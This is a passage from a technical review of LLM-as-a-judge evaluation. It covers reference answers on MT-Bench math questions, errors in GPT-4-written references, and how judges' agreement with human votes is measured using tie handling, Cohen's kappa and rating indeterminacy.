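Zheng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first is a solve-first prompt, with instructions to solve the problem independently step by step, compare both answers with that solution, correct any mistakes and then give a verdict. The verdict codes and the warnings about order and length stay the same.

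This prompt has a weakness: the judge sees both answers before it starts its own solution. One question asked how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The inequality holds for x between −15 and 5, so the integers run from −14 to 4, a total of 19. The first assistant answered 19 without showing any work. The second found the right range but counted 20 integers in it. Given the solve-first prompt, GPT-4 repeated the second assistant's solution almost word for word, including the miscount, and picked that assistant as the winner. When asked the question separately, GPT-4 split the range in two, counted 10 integers in one part and 9 in the other, and got 19.

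The second remedy is to have the judge solve the problem before it sees the answers. In one call, the judge receives only the question and writes a solution. A script inserts this solution into a new prompt as the reference answer, between the question and the two assistants' answers. In the next call, the judge compares each answer with the reference, corrects any mistakes and gives its verdict. The assistants' answers can't affect the reference's content, though they can still influence how the judge reads it.

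Generating a reference adds little computation because the judge uses the same one for every pair of answers to a question. Comparing six models in both orders takes 30 calls per question, and generating the reference takes one more. With the solve-first prompt, the judge writes a new solution in each of the 30 calls.

### The 2023 test

Zheng and colleagues tested the prompts on answers by LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten math questions. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, which gave 20 cases per prompt. They counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

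| Prompt | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Solve first | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Reference answer | 3 of 20 | 15% |

A judge can fail in this sense and still give a defensible verdict. GPT-4's claim that the books cost $295 is a failure, but choosing that answer over $115 is defensible because it is closer to the right total. If only correctness counts, two wrong answers should tie. The measure also doesn't count correct answers that the judge rejects, so a judge that rejected every answer would have no failures. The test probably contained few correct answers, since both models were weak at math. Vicuna-13B had a win rate of 18.0% on the benchmark's math questions, and LLaMA-13B had 7.5%.

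Each question appears twice with the same two answers, so the 20 cases are not independent, and one question can account for two failures. The reference prompt had 11 fewer failures than the default prompt, so it did better on at least six of the ten questions. If it did better on exactly six and worse on none, a split that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 3% of the time. This is reasonably good evidence that the reference prompt reduced failures on questions like these.

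The evidence that the reference prompt is better than the solve-first prompt is much weaker. They differ by three failures, which could come from only two questions. By chance, two questions would both change in the same direction half the time. The inequality example is a good reason to prefer a separate solution, but the test doesn't establish how much it helps.

The judge failed eight fewer times with the solve-first prompt than with the default prompt, a difference that could come from as few as four questions. Some of the improvement may also come from the solve-first prompt's shorter list of criteria. Both math prompts tell the judge to consider correctness and helpfulness, whereas the default prompt also lists relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail.

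### Errors in the MT-Bench references

A reference answer that the judge writes can be wrong, and many of those in MT-Bench were. According to Inflection AI's model announcement, *Inflection-2.5* (2024), nearly 25% of the benchmark's reasoning, math and coding examples had incorrect reference solutions or questions with flawed premises. Inflection AI corrected these examples and released the new version. The company had an interest in the outcome, since it found that its own model's results on the corrected version were closer to what it expected from other benchmarks.

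A separate check supports the company's criticism. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 references for the math and reasoning questions were wrong or inconsistent. This share is higher than the one Inflection AI found, but they didn't include coding, and the two groups may have counted examples differently.

One of the errors is in the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct area is half the absolute value of 0 − 3 − 3, which is 3. The reference had a plus sign in front of the first 3, which gave an area of 0 and the false conclusion that the three points lie on a line. A judge that followed this reference would reject the right answer and accept one with the same sign error.

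MT-Bench's standard judging scripts supply references for math and reasoning questions by default, so errors like this could affect every model's score in those categories, though not necessarily equally. A model that tends to make the same mistakes as GPT-4 benefits from GPT-4's wrong references, while a model that solves those problems correctly loses points.

### When the judge writes its own reference

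Krumdick and colleagues tested how much a reference helps when the judge can answer the question itself and when it can't. They used the 40 corrected MT-Bench questions and 160 new questions about business and finance. Experts wrote the new questions and their solutions by hand, which took about an hour per question. In one question, a company leases telephones for two years from April 1, 2023, with three payments that total $21,000. The judge has to recognize that the accounts for 2023 should show nine months of the cost, or $7,875, rather than the $3,000 the company paid that year.

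Six models answered all 200 questions, and three analysts with degrees in finance labeled each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. An answer with any wrong part counted as incorrect. Krumdick and colleagues removed the 13% of cases in which the analysts reached no consensus or were mostly unsure. They built pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from the rest, and five of the six models had to pick the more correct answer in each pair.

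The table gives each judge's agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Judge's own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
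| Phi 4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Incorrect | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Giving judges their own answers as references improved agreement for all five judges on the questions they could answer. On questions they got wrong, it lowered agreement for four judges and made no difference for Phi 4. Most of these drops are within the margins of error of about ±0.1.

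Whether a judge should write its own references therefore depends on how often it can solve the problems:

change in accuracy = share solved × gain when right − share not solved × loss when wrong

If the correct answer comes first in half of the pairs, accuracy is (1 + kappa)/2. By this formula, GPT-4o's own references raised its judging accuracy from 89% to 93% on questions it could solve and lowered it from 65% to 58% on the others. Its references therefore improve overall accuracy only if it solves more than about 64% of the questions. It solved about 70%, so they would improve overall accuracy by less than one point if the pairs were spread evenly over the questions. Human references would improve it by about 13 points.

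When given a correct human-written solution, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the analysts almost equally well on the questions it had solved and on those it hadn't. This suggests that, without a reference, it judged the unsolved questions less well mainly because it lacked the correct answer. Questions that a model gets wrong also tend to be harder, but the difficulty of comparing their answers is unlikely to be the main reason.

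The results were less clear when the judges graded one answer at a time. On questions that the judge had got wrong, its own reference raised kappa from 0.13 to 0.23 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but lowered it slightly for the other three. Agreement stayed poor in every case, whereas human references raised kappa to between 0.56 and 0.81.

#### How closely judging depends on solving

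*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied the same dependence with 11 judges and 21 tasks, including grade-school math problems, multiple-choice questions and MT-Bench writing. The judges again assessed one answer at a time. For each question, Lin and colleagues recorded whether the judge could answer it (G), whether the judge labeled the other model's answer correctly (J), and whether that answer was correct (A).

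A simple correlation between G and J can mislead, because A affects both. If a question is easy, the judge and the other model will both tend to answer it correctly. A judge that calls most answers correct will then also label that answer correctly, whether or not it used its own knowledge. Lin and colleagues therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the linear influence of A:

r(G, J given A) = [r(G, J) − r(G, A) × r(J, A)] / √([1 − r(G, A)²] × [1 − r(J, A)²])

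Without a reference, a model's ability to solve questions was generally only weakly correlated with its ability to judge answers. Giving the judge its own answer as a reference raised the correlation by an average of 0.35. Lin and colleagues see this as a practical advantage because developers could then choose a judge by testing how well it answers questions.

However, a higher correlation means that the judge's verdicts depend more on its own solution, which doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. They should improve where the solution is right and may get worse where it is wrong, as Krumdick and colleagues found with pairs.

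### Human-written and wrong references

Human references may work better because people wrote them or because they are correct. To find out which, Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges GPT-4o references that people had checked and found correct. With these references, most of the advantage of human references disappeared. The researchers conclude that a developer can have a model write the solutions and pay people only to check them.

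Judges tend to be too lenient with their own answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that this bias was especially large when the judge had no reference or had written the reference itself. Human references reduced both the bias and the overall number of errors. If the judge's own model is among those being compared, a checked solution from a different model is probably the safer choice, although Krumdick and colleagues didn't test this directly.

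Wrong references did more harm than irrelevant ones. A judge given a reference with an incorrect answer often rejected correct answers, as one would expect if it relied on the reference. A randomly chosen, unrelated reference didn't have this effect. A nearly correct solution with one mistake can therefore be worse than no reference, because it shows no obvious sign of being wrong.

Judges also accepted some answers that contradicted a wrong reference. In most of these cases, the judge incorrectly reported that the answer matched the reference. In others, the judge identified the reference as wrong, disregarded it and graded the answer correctly.

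The agreement figures for human references may be somewhat too high. The analysts saw the same human-written solutions when they labeled the answers, so a judge given those solutions could agree with them partly because both relied on the same text. If a solution contained an error, both might repeat it. The finance experts' solutions went through at least two checks, which reduces this concern, but the comparison still favors the human references over the others.

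### Judges that override the reference

A correct reference helps only if the judge uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges do so by replacing correct references with false ones and telling judges to grade answers by the reference alone. The questions were factual rather than mathematical, and the judges graded one answer at a time. For a question whose original reference was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, a plausible replacement was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and a random one was Joyce John II, who has nothing to do with football.

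Each judge graded one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the false replacement. When given the replacement, the judge should have accepted the second answer and rejected the first. The table shows the accuracy of five of the 13 judges on SciQ, a set of science questions. Since half of the answers should pass, guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Original reference | Random replacement | Original reference | Plausible replacement |
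|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen 3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

(The two columns for the original reference differ because one of the two answers that each judge graded matched the replacement, and the replacement was different in each test.)

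GPT-4o's accuracy fell to chance with random replacements, while GPT-5's fell by only 2.3 points. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four collections of questions. Size didn't explain the difference, as some larger models ignored the reference more often than smaller ones from the same family. The reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B did much better than the ordinary version.

The judges' most common mistake was to reject an answer that matched the false reference. To check whether they had misunderstood the task, Lee and colleagues took questions on which a judge disagreed with the original reference and replaced that reference with the judge's own answer. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared, so the errors came from the conflict between the false references and the judges' own answers. With false references, the drop was larger when the reference named a famous person than when it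 named an obscure one. It was smaller for facts that change quickly, about which a model is likely to be less certain.

Changing the prompt only partly helped GPT-4o. On SciQ with random replacements, a more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced the drop in accuracy from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking for reasoning first increased the drop to 66.2 points, although it reduced the drop for plausible replacements from 22.0 to 17.8 points. When the reference looked absurd, reasoning first seems to have made GPT-4o more likely to disregard the instruction.

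Overriding a reference appears to be less of a problem in math. When given human references, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.83 on questions that it had answered incorrectly, so it must usually have accepted a solution that contradicted its own. A worked solution, unlike a bare name, has steps that the judge can check. The false references in the factual test were also deliberately wrong, and some did not fit the meaning of the question.

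Letting judges override references could also help, since a judge that always follows them will mark the triangle's correct area wrong. However, a judge that relies on its own answer will ignore a correct reference if it has misinterpreted the problem. The 2023 reference prompt doesn't tell the judge what to do when its answer differs from the reference. A developer could have the judge report these cases separately, so that a person can check the reference before it affects every model's score.

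### References outside math

References can also help judges with questions that have no single correct answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 11 open-weight judges on five collections of answer pairs with human preferences. GPT-4o, which was stronger than any of the judges, wrote the references. The judges compared each pair in both orders, and the table gives their average agreement with people.

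| Prompt | Source of reference | All five collections | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| New prompt without reference | None | 73.7% | 70.9% |
| Basic, with reference | Judge | 73.3% | 73.5% |
| Basic, with reference | GPT-4o | 74.0% | 74.5% |
| Choose the answer closer to the reference | GPT-4o | 77.7% | 76.3% |
| Detailed instructions for using the reference | GPT-4o | 79.1% | 76.7% |

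Adding GPT-4o's answer to the basic prompt as a reference raised agreement by only 1.7 points. The judges did much better when the instructions explained how to use the reference, for example by checking facts against it and seeing how it meets the user's request. With the basic prompt, results were similar whether the judge or GPT-4o had written the reference.

The improvement varied widely between collections. With the detailed instructions, agreement rose from 61.7% to 74.9% on a set of adversarial pairs, but on MT-Bench it was only 0.2 points above the 76.5% reached by the best prompt without a reference. A correct final answer to a math problem rules out all others, but MT-Bench questions such as the Hawaii travel post have many good answers, and a reference shows only one of them. The detailed prompt also discourages content beyond the reference, which could penalize a useful addition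 or an original approach.

References also raised average agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. The judges may have made fewer random errors, but a shared reference can also give them shared preferences, such as for answers that resemble GPT-4o's. The rise in agreement with people suggests that at least part of the change was a real improvement.

Shi, Liu and colleagues then used such judges in training. Two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, first learned from reference answers by DeepSeek-V3 and then improved further by judging their own outputs. When they judged with references, they scored on average 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points higher on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of chat ability, than when they judged without them. Language models also score these benchmarks, so the gains are evidence that other model judges rate the answers higher, not that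 people do.

### Whether strong judges still need references

The best judges now recognize correct answers far more reliably without reference answers. On JudgeBench, the set of 350 pairs that Norman and colleagues used alongside MT-Bench, accuracy rose from 66.7% for GPT-4o to 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Norman and colleagues limited the models' reasoning where they could, so these judges might do even better in normal use.

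Krumdick and colleagues note that models did very poorly on JudgeBench when it was new, even with references they had written themselves. The overall accuracy of 96.4%, however, combines math with coding and other subjects, so it doesn't measure math judging alone.

On easy math, judges weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro do well without reference answers. Lin and colleagues tested 11 judges on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems much like the one about the bookstore. The judges' F1 scores, which fall when a judge accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones, ranged from 96.6% to 98.7% on problems they could solve and from 0% to 90.9% on problems they couldn't. However, scores such as 0% and 33.3% suggest that the second group had too few problems to learn much from.

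The judges still called too many answers correct, by 1 to 7 percentage points on the easy math problems in GSM8K, 11 to 22 on harder multiple-choice questions, and 23 to 36 on MT-Bench writing. In 2023, GPT-4 with the default prompt accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because many of the answers in the newer one were correct, but a reference answer probably adds little for grade-school problems today.

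Every pair in JudgeBench contains a right answer and a wrong one, so the judge only has to find the better of the two. Both answers to the bookstore question were wrong, so the proper verdict on correctness was a tie. A judge can score perfectly on JudgeBench and still declare a winner between two wrong answers. The pairs in *No Free Labels* have the same limitation. Without a reference, on questions it could solve, GPT-4o had a kappa of only 0.46 when deciding whether a single answer was correct, compared with 0.78 when choosing between two answers. A test of whether a judge uses its tie option properly in math should include pairs in which both answers are wrong.

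Judging a long proof is different from checking a final answer. With a numerical problem, the judge can compare the last line of an answer with that of the reference. In a proof, the question already states the conclusion, so a faulty proof ends with the same conclusion as a sound one. A sound proof may also take a completely different route from the reference. The judge therefore has to check each step, and a reference can help it understand the problem but isn't enough to decide the verdict. The results for word problems, science facts and finance questions are weak evidence of how well judges assess proofs.

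Strong judges benefit most from references on problems they can't solve, where the references they write themselves are wrong. These hard problems also matter most for ranking the leading models, since every leading model solves the easy ones. Krumdick and colleagues expect the verdicts of a judge weaker than the models it compares to become less reliable as the gap grows. A correct solution from another source can narrow that gap. Their results suggest that even Qwen 2.5 7B with good references agrees with people better than GPT-4o does with unchecked references written by a model.

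## Comparisons with human votes

For questions without an answer key, researchers check a judge's verdicts against human votes. In the best-known result, from 2023, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time, excluding ties. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%.

### The 2023 votes

Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 voters, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities, and treated them as experts because they were more skilled than typical crowd workers. Each voter compared answers to at least 20 randomly chosen MT-Bench questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. The answers came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B.

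The voters saw two anonymous answers to the first turn of a question and voted, then did the same for the second turn. They received nearly the same instructions as the judge, plus a request to use the tie button sparingly. They could skip up to five questions if they weren't confident. For some questions, such as those in math and reasoning, they could see a reference solution, so their votes on those questions may reflect the solution as much as their own views.

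When a vote differed from GPT-4's verdict, the voter saw GPT-4's explanation and could keep the vote, change it or call the explanation wrong. Voters found the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's verdicts could help people judge better. But GPT-4 also wrote sensible explanations for opposite verdicts on the same pair of answers about Japanese etiquette, so a reasonable explanation is weak evidence that a verdict is right. A fairer test would also have shown voters who agreed with GPT-4 an argument for the other answer.

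Zheng and colleagues also drew a random sample of 3,000 votes on single-turn conversations from the first 30,000 on Chatbot Arena. These votes came from 2,114 IP addresses and covered nine models. Each visitor voted only on answers to their own questions, so this sample cannot show how often two people agree.

### Agreement with and without ties

Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the chance that two raters, one drawn at random from each of two groups, give the same label on a random question. Three-way agreement counts all votes, using the labels first, second and tie, and treats a judge's inconsistent pairs as ties. Tie-excluded agreement keeps only cases where both raters chose a winner. Random labels would agree 33% of the time on the three-way measure and 50% on the tie-excluded one.

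| Raters | Three-way agreement | Votes | Tie-excluded agreement | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first turn: GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 1,343 | 85% | 859 |
| MT-Bench, first turn: Claude-v1 and a person | 54% | 1,341 | 85% | 648 |
| MT-Bench, first turn: two people | 63% | 721 | 81% | 479 |
| Arena: GPT-4 and a person | 64% | 3,066 | 87% | 1,944 |
| Arena: GPT-3.5 and a person | 54% | 3,061 | 83% | 1,567 |
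| Arena: Claude-v1 and a person | 53% | 3,062 | 84% | 1,475 |

GPT-4's 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench covers only the 859 of 1,343 votes (64%) in which neither GPT-4's verdict nor the person's was a tie. Agreement across all 1,343 votes was 66%, which implies that GPT-4 and the person agreed on about 156 of the other 484, or roughly a third.

Claude-v1 had the same tie-excluded agreement as GPT-4, although it was far more sensitive to answer order. The swap rule turned its contradictory verdicts into ties, which the tie-excluded measure then dropped. This left only the 48% of votes on which both Claude-v1 and the person had a clear preference. Similarly, in the Arena results, the three judges were within four points of one another when ties were excluded, but GPT-4 led by at least ten points when they were included. Vicuna-13B, after training on Arena votes, also reached 85.5% agreement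 without ties but only 56.8% with them.

A high agreement rate that excludes ties therefore shows that a judge usually agrees with people when it reaches a stable verdict, but not how often it reaches one.

Agreement also depends on how different the compared models are. For each pair of models, Zheng and colleagues plotted how often GPT-4 agreed with people, excluding ties, against the difference in the models' win rates. Agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. The overall 85% includes many easy comparisons, such as those between GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B. A developer comparing two similar models should expect agreement closer to 70%.

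### Why agreement between two people is not the ceiling

GPT-4's 85% agreement with people, compared with 81% between two people, is weak evidence that it judged better than a person, because the difference is about as large as its margin of error and the two figures cover different pairs. GPT-4's figure includes only pairs on which it named the same winner in both orders, and those are probably easier than average. The figure for two people also includes pairs on which GPT-4 had no stable preference. The three-way figures avoid this selection and are closer, at 66% for GPT-4 and 63% for two people on the first turn, and 66% and 67% on the second.

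A judge could agree with people more often than people agree with one another, even on the same pairs of answers. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, while a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three people.

The same holds for larger groups. If a share p of people prefer one answer and the rest prefer the other, the chance that two random people agree is

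p² + (1 − p)²

If 90% of people prefer the same answer in every pair, two randomly chosen people agree 82% of the time, but a judge that always picks the more popular answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 90% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues also compared each vote with the majority of human votes on the same pair. When no label had a majority, they split the credit evenly. On the first turn, individual people matched the majority 90% of the time excluding ties and 81% including them. Zheng and colleagues describe this agreement as the upper bound on how often GPT-4 could agree with people. GPT-4 matched the majority 85% of the time excluding ties and 67% including them.

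These figures don't show that GPT-4 was worse than an individual voter, because each person's own vote helps to form the majority. If two people vote and disagree, each gets half credit, and if they agree, both get full credit. A person's agreement with the majority is then

(1 + agreement between two people) / 2

The formula also works for three voters, as long as at least two of them agree. It gives 90.5% for the 81% agreement without ties and 81.5% for the 63% agreement with ties, almost exactly the published figures. The human-majority figures therefore add little to the agreement between two people. The majority did not include a vote from GPT-4, which would have raised GPT-4's agreement with it.

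With so few voters per pair, 90% may also be higher than any judge could reach among people in general. Suppose people are unanimous on 62% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 38%. Two people would then agree 81% of the time, and no judge could agree with people more often than that, because any choice on a divided pair matches only half of them. The highest possible agreement depends on whether disagreement is spread over all pairs or concentrated in a few, and measuring this requires many votes on each pair.

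The 2023 study's published comparison with a human majority used MT-Bench, and individual voters agreed with that majority more often than GPT-4 did. Later accounts sometimes overstate this result. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that the study found GPT-4 agreed with the human consensus on Chatbot Arena more often than individual people did.

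### Cohen's kappa and the 21-judge study

Two raters can agree by luck, and more easily with two labels than with three. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the sum, across all labels, of one rater's share of votes for a label times the other rater's share for the same label. If both raters use two labels equally often, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. With three equally common labels, it is one third.

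Norman and colleagues report tie-excluded agreement of 79% to 85% and kappa of 0.38 to 0.51 for their 21 judges on MT-Bench. They drop a comparison only if the human label is a tie, so a judge's tie counts as wrong when the person chose a winner. The 2023 measure dropped such cases.

The two figures differed by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement. They write that with three balanced labels, where chance agreement is about one third, agreement of 80% to 85% corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

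The formula gives a different value. If agreement is 85% and chance agreement is one third, kappa is 0.78. Removing human ties leaves two labels, and with chance agreement of one half, kappa is (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.70. Chance correction alone would reduce 85% to 0.48 only if chance agreement were 71%, which is far too high for balanced labels.

Much of the gap instead appears to come from leaving ties out of one figure and not the other. Norman and colleagues define kappa over the full set of human labels, which on MT-Bench includes ties. They don't report three-way agreement, but the definition of kappa allows an estimate. With chance agreement of one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to

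0.48 × (1 − 1/3) + 1/3 = 65%

The estimate isn't very sensitive to the assumed rate of chance agreement, since a rate of 40% would give 69%. The estimate also fits the figure that excludes ties. If people declare ties on a quarter of pairs, a judge that never declares ties and agrees with them on 85% of the other pairs agrees with them on 64% of all pairs.

The last column of the table applies this calculation to eight of the judges.

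| Judge | Tie-excluded agreement | Kappa | Estimated three-way agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.1% | 0.484 | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 63% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 60% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.376 | 58% |

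Results on data without ties support this explanation. Every pair in RewardBench has one preferred answer and one rejected answer, so chance agreement is about one half and kappa should be close to twice the agreement rate, minus one. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 94.3% of the labels, which gives an expected kappa of 0.886, and the reported kappa is 0.879. For GPT-4o, the expected kappa is 0.766 and the reported kappa is 0.745. MT-Bench is the only benchmark where kappa is much lower than expected after correcting for chance.

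*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of AI systems for caregivers, collected three human votes on each of 400 pairs. The judge gave each pair one of three labels and matched the human majority on 81.3% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.64. Here the agreement rate and kappa cover the same pairs and labels, and they differ by only 17 points.

The kappa of 0.48 for judges in 2026 is therefore similar to GPT-4's three-way agreement of 66% in 2023, which would be a kappa of about 0.49 if chance agreement was one third. On the same assumption, the figures for agreement between two people, 63% and 67%, would be kappas of about 0.45 and 0.5. The comparison is rough because Norman and colleagues used one verdict per pair for this test, whereas the 2023 study used the swap rule. Still, the best judges seem to agree with an MT-Bench voter about as often as another voter would, so a better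 judge would have little room to score higher on these votes.

Ties affect agreement between judges in the same way. *MindTailor* (2026) compared three judges' verdicts on replies that offered emotional support. Pairs of judges agreed on 66% to 76% of all items, ties included, and on 82% to 91% of items where neither judge declared a tie. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in AI responses, found that large differences in how often eight judges declared ties changed their raw agreement and kappa.

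As *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) points out, kappa can also be low despite high raw agreement when one label is much more common than the others, for example when one model wins most comparisons. Suppose that a judge and a person each prefer model X on 90 of 100 pairs and agree on 86. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so kappa is only 0.22. If each had preferred X on half of the pairs, the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72. The low kappa correctly indicates that the judge gives little information about which few pairs model X loses, even though the judge and the person agree that X wins overall.

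A judge's agreement with human votes is easiest to interpret when a report gives three-way agreement, tie-excluded agreement, kappa computed on the same labels as one of these, and the number of votes used for each.

### Systematic differences between judges and people

An agreement rate doesn't show whether disagreements are random or follow a pattern. To test whether judges prefer their own answers, Zheng and colleagues compared models' win rates under human and model judges. The win rates were mostly close, but GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. Both also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself, so the results were inconclusive.

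Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, developed a statistical method for finding such patterns. They assume that people's preference between two answers can be expressed as a hidden score, and that a judge's score is related to it as follows:

judge's score = β × people's score + γ₁ × feature₁ + γ₂ × feature₂ + …

The features are measurable differences between the two answers, such as length. A positive γ means the judge values a feature more than people do, a negative γ means it values the feature less, and zero means both give it the same weight. Two cutoffs turn each score into a win for one answer, a tie, or a win for the other. The cutoffs can differ between people and the judge, so the model can represent a judge that declares ties more or less readily than people.

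The people's scores are hidden, but Maia Polo and colleagues could work out the judge's scores from the probabilities it assigns to its three verdicts. They read these probabilities directly for the GPT models. The other judges reasoned before each verdict, so the researchers sampled up to 50 verdicts per pair and estimated the probabilities from the counts. They then estimated the γ values by finding the combination of the judge's score and features that best predicted the human votes.

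The method was applied to 5,000 single-turn Arena conversations and six judges. The analysis started with 47 features and grouped those that were strongly correlated. Three features had a statistically significant γ for every judge.

| Judge | Length | Creativity and engagement | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.54 | −0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.02 | −0.64 | 0.50 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −1.17 | −0.78 | 0.66 |
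| Prometheus-v2 | −1.20 | −0.77 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.61 | −1.10 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −2.05 | −1.27 | 0.74 |

People gave more weight than the judges to length and creativity, and less to bold text. The values are in log-odds per standard deviation of the feature. If people would rate two pairs alike but one has an extra standard deviation of length, its odds of a favorable verdict are lower by a factor of about 1.7 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and almost 8 with GPT-4.1-nano. GPT-4.1, the strongest of the general models, was closest to people on all three features.

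The result for length is consistent with the finding that the 2023 judges often preferred answers padded with repeated lists. A judge can favor long answers and still favor them less than people do. If it does, a correction that removes its preference for length would move its verdicts further from human votes. That would be a drawback for a developer who wants to predict votes, but may be desirable to one who thinks that voters overvalue length.

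The judges' instructions may explain the result for creativity. Arena visitors often try out models for fun, and the judges were not told to value creativity. The default MT-Bench prompt mentions creativity, so the gap could be smaller there. When Maia Polo and colleagues separated technical requests from others, they found no significant differences on the technical ones, which suggests that judges and people differ mainly on taste. But the split left fewer conversations in each group, which makes real differences harder to detect.

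All these results are associations. Longer answers may contain more facts or examples, and people may be responding to those. To show that length itself matters, an experimenter would have to change only an answer's length.

The six judges had similar patterns of disagreement with people, and Maia Polo and colleagues suspect that similar training data and methods are the cause. *LLMAdBench* also found structured agreement among its eight judges and concluded that adding judges doesn't necessarily add independent measurements. Errors that judges share don't cancel out when they vote. A majority vote of the eight matched human labels less well than a single Qwen3 8B model trained on human preferences did.

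### Questions with more than one defensible label

Some disagreements arise because two labels are both reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy. They separate human votes into people's considered views, mistakes such as lapses in attention, and the way people choose when they find several options acceptable but may give only one. In their model, the observed votes are the result of applying the other two to the considered views:

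observed votes = effect of forced choice × (effect of mistakes × considered views)

A table of probabilities describes each effect. The table for mistakes gives the chance that a person who holds one view reports another. The table for forced choice gives the chance that a person who accepts both A and B picks A.

The last step can change the majority label. Suppose that 40% of people could defend only A as the better answer, 20% only B, and 40% either one. If the undecided people all pick A, A wins by 80% to 20%. If they all pick B, perhaps because it is longer, B wins by 60% to 40%. A judge that chose A would be counted as right in the first case and wrong in the second, although people's views of the answers are the same in both.

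If voters can instead mark every defensible label, 80% accept A and 60% accept B, so neither verdict is clearly wrong. Guerdan and colleagues collect such sets of labels and compare how often people and the judge accept each label.

In simulations of how well different human ratings identified the best judge, collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped more than any other change tested. When the options covered every view a rater might have, one rating per item worked as well as three did with incomplete options. Rater mistakes mattered less than expected because they lower the measured agreement of all judges and often leave the ranking of judges unchanged, whereas forced choice can change that ranking.

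*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), the final version of the work, extends the original toxicity experiment to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected for their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected using sets of acceptable labels.

### Whether human votes are a sound standard

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, argue that human votes are too unreliable to serve as a gold standard. People disagree with one another, overlook small errors in long answers, and may favor an answer that confirms a false belief. Careful judging is also slow, and graduate-level raters in their experiment took an average of 7.3 minutes per comparison on an easy set of answers from six different models and 10.4 minutes on a hard set from a single model.

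Twenty raters compared answers to 50 questions in both orders. The result changed with the order on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 judges, the figures were 7.2% and 25.0% on the full set of 650 questions.

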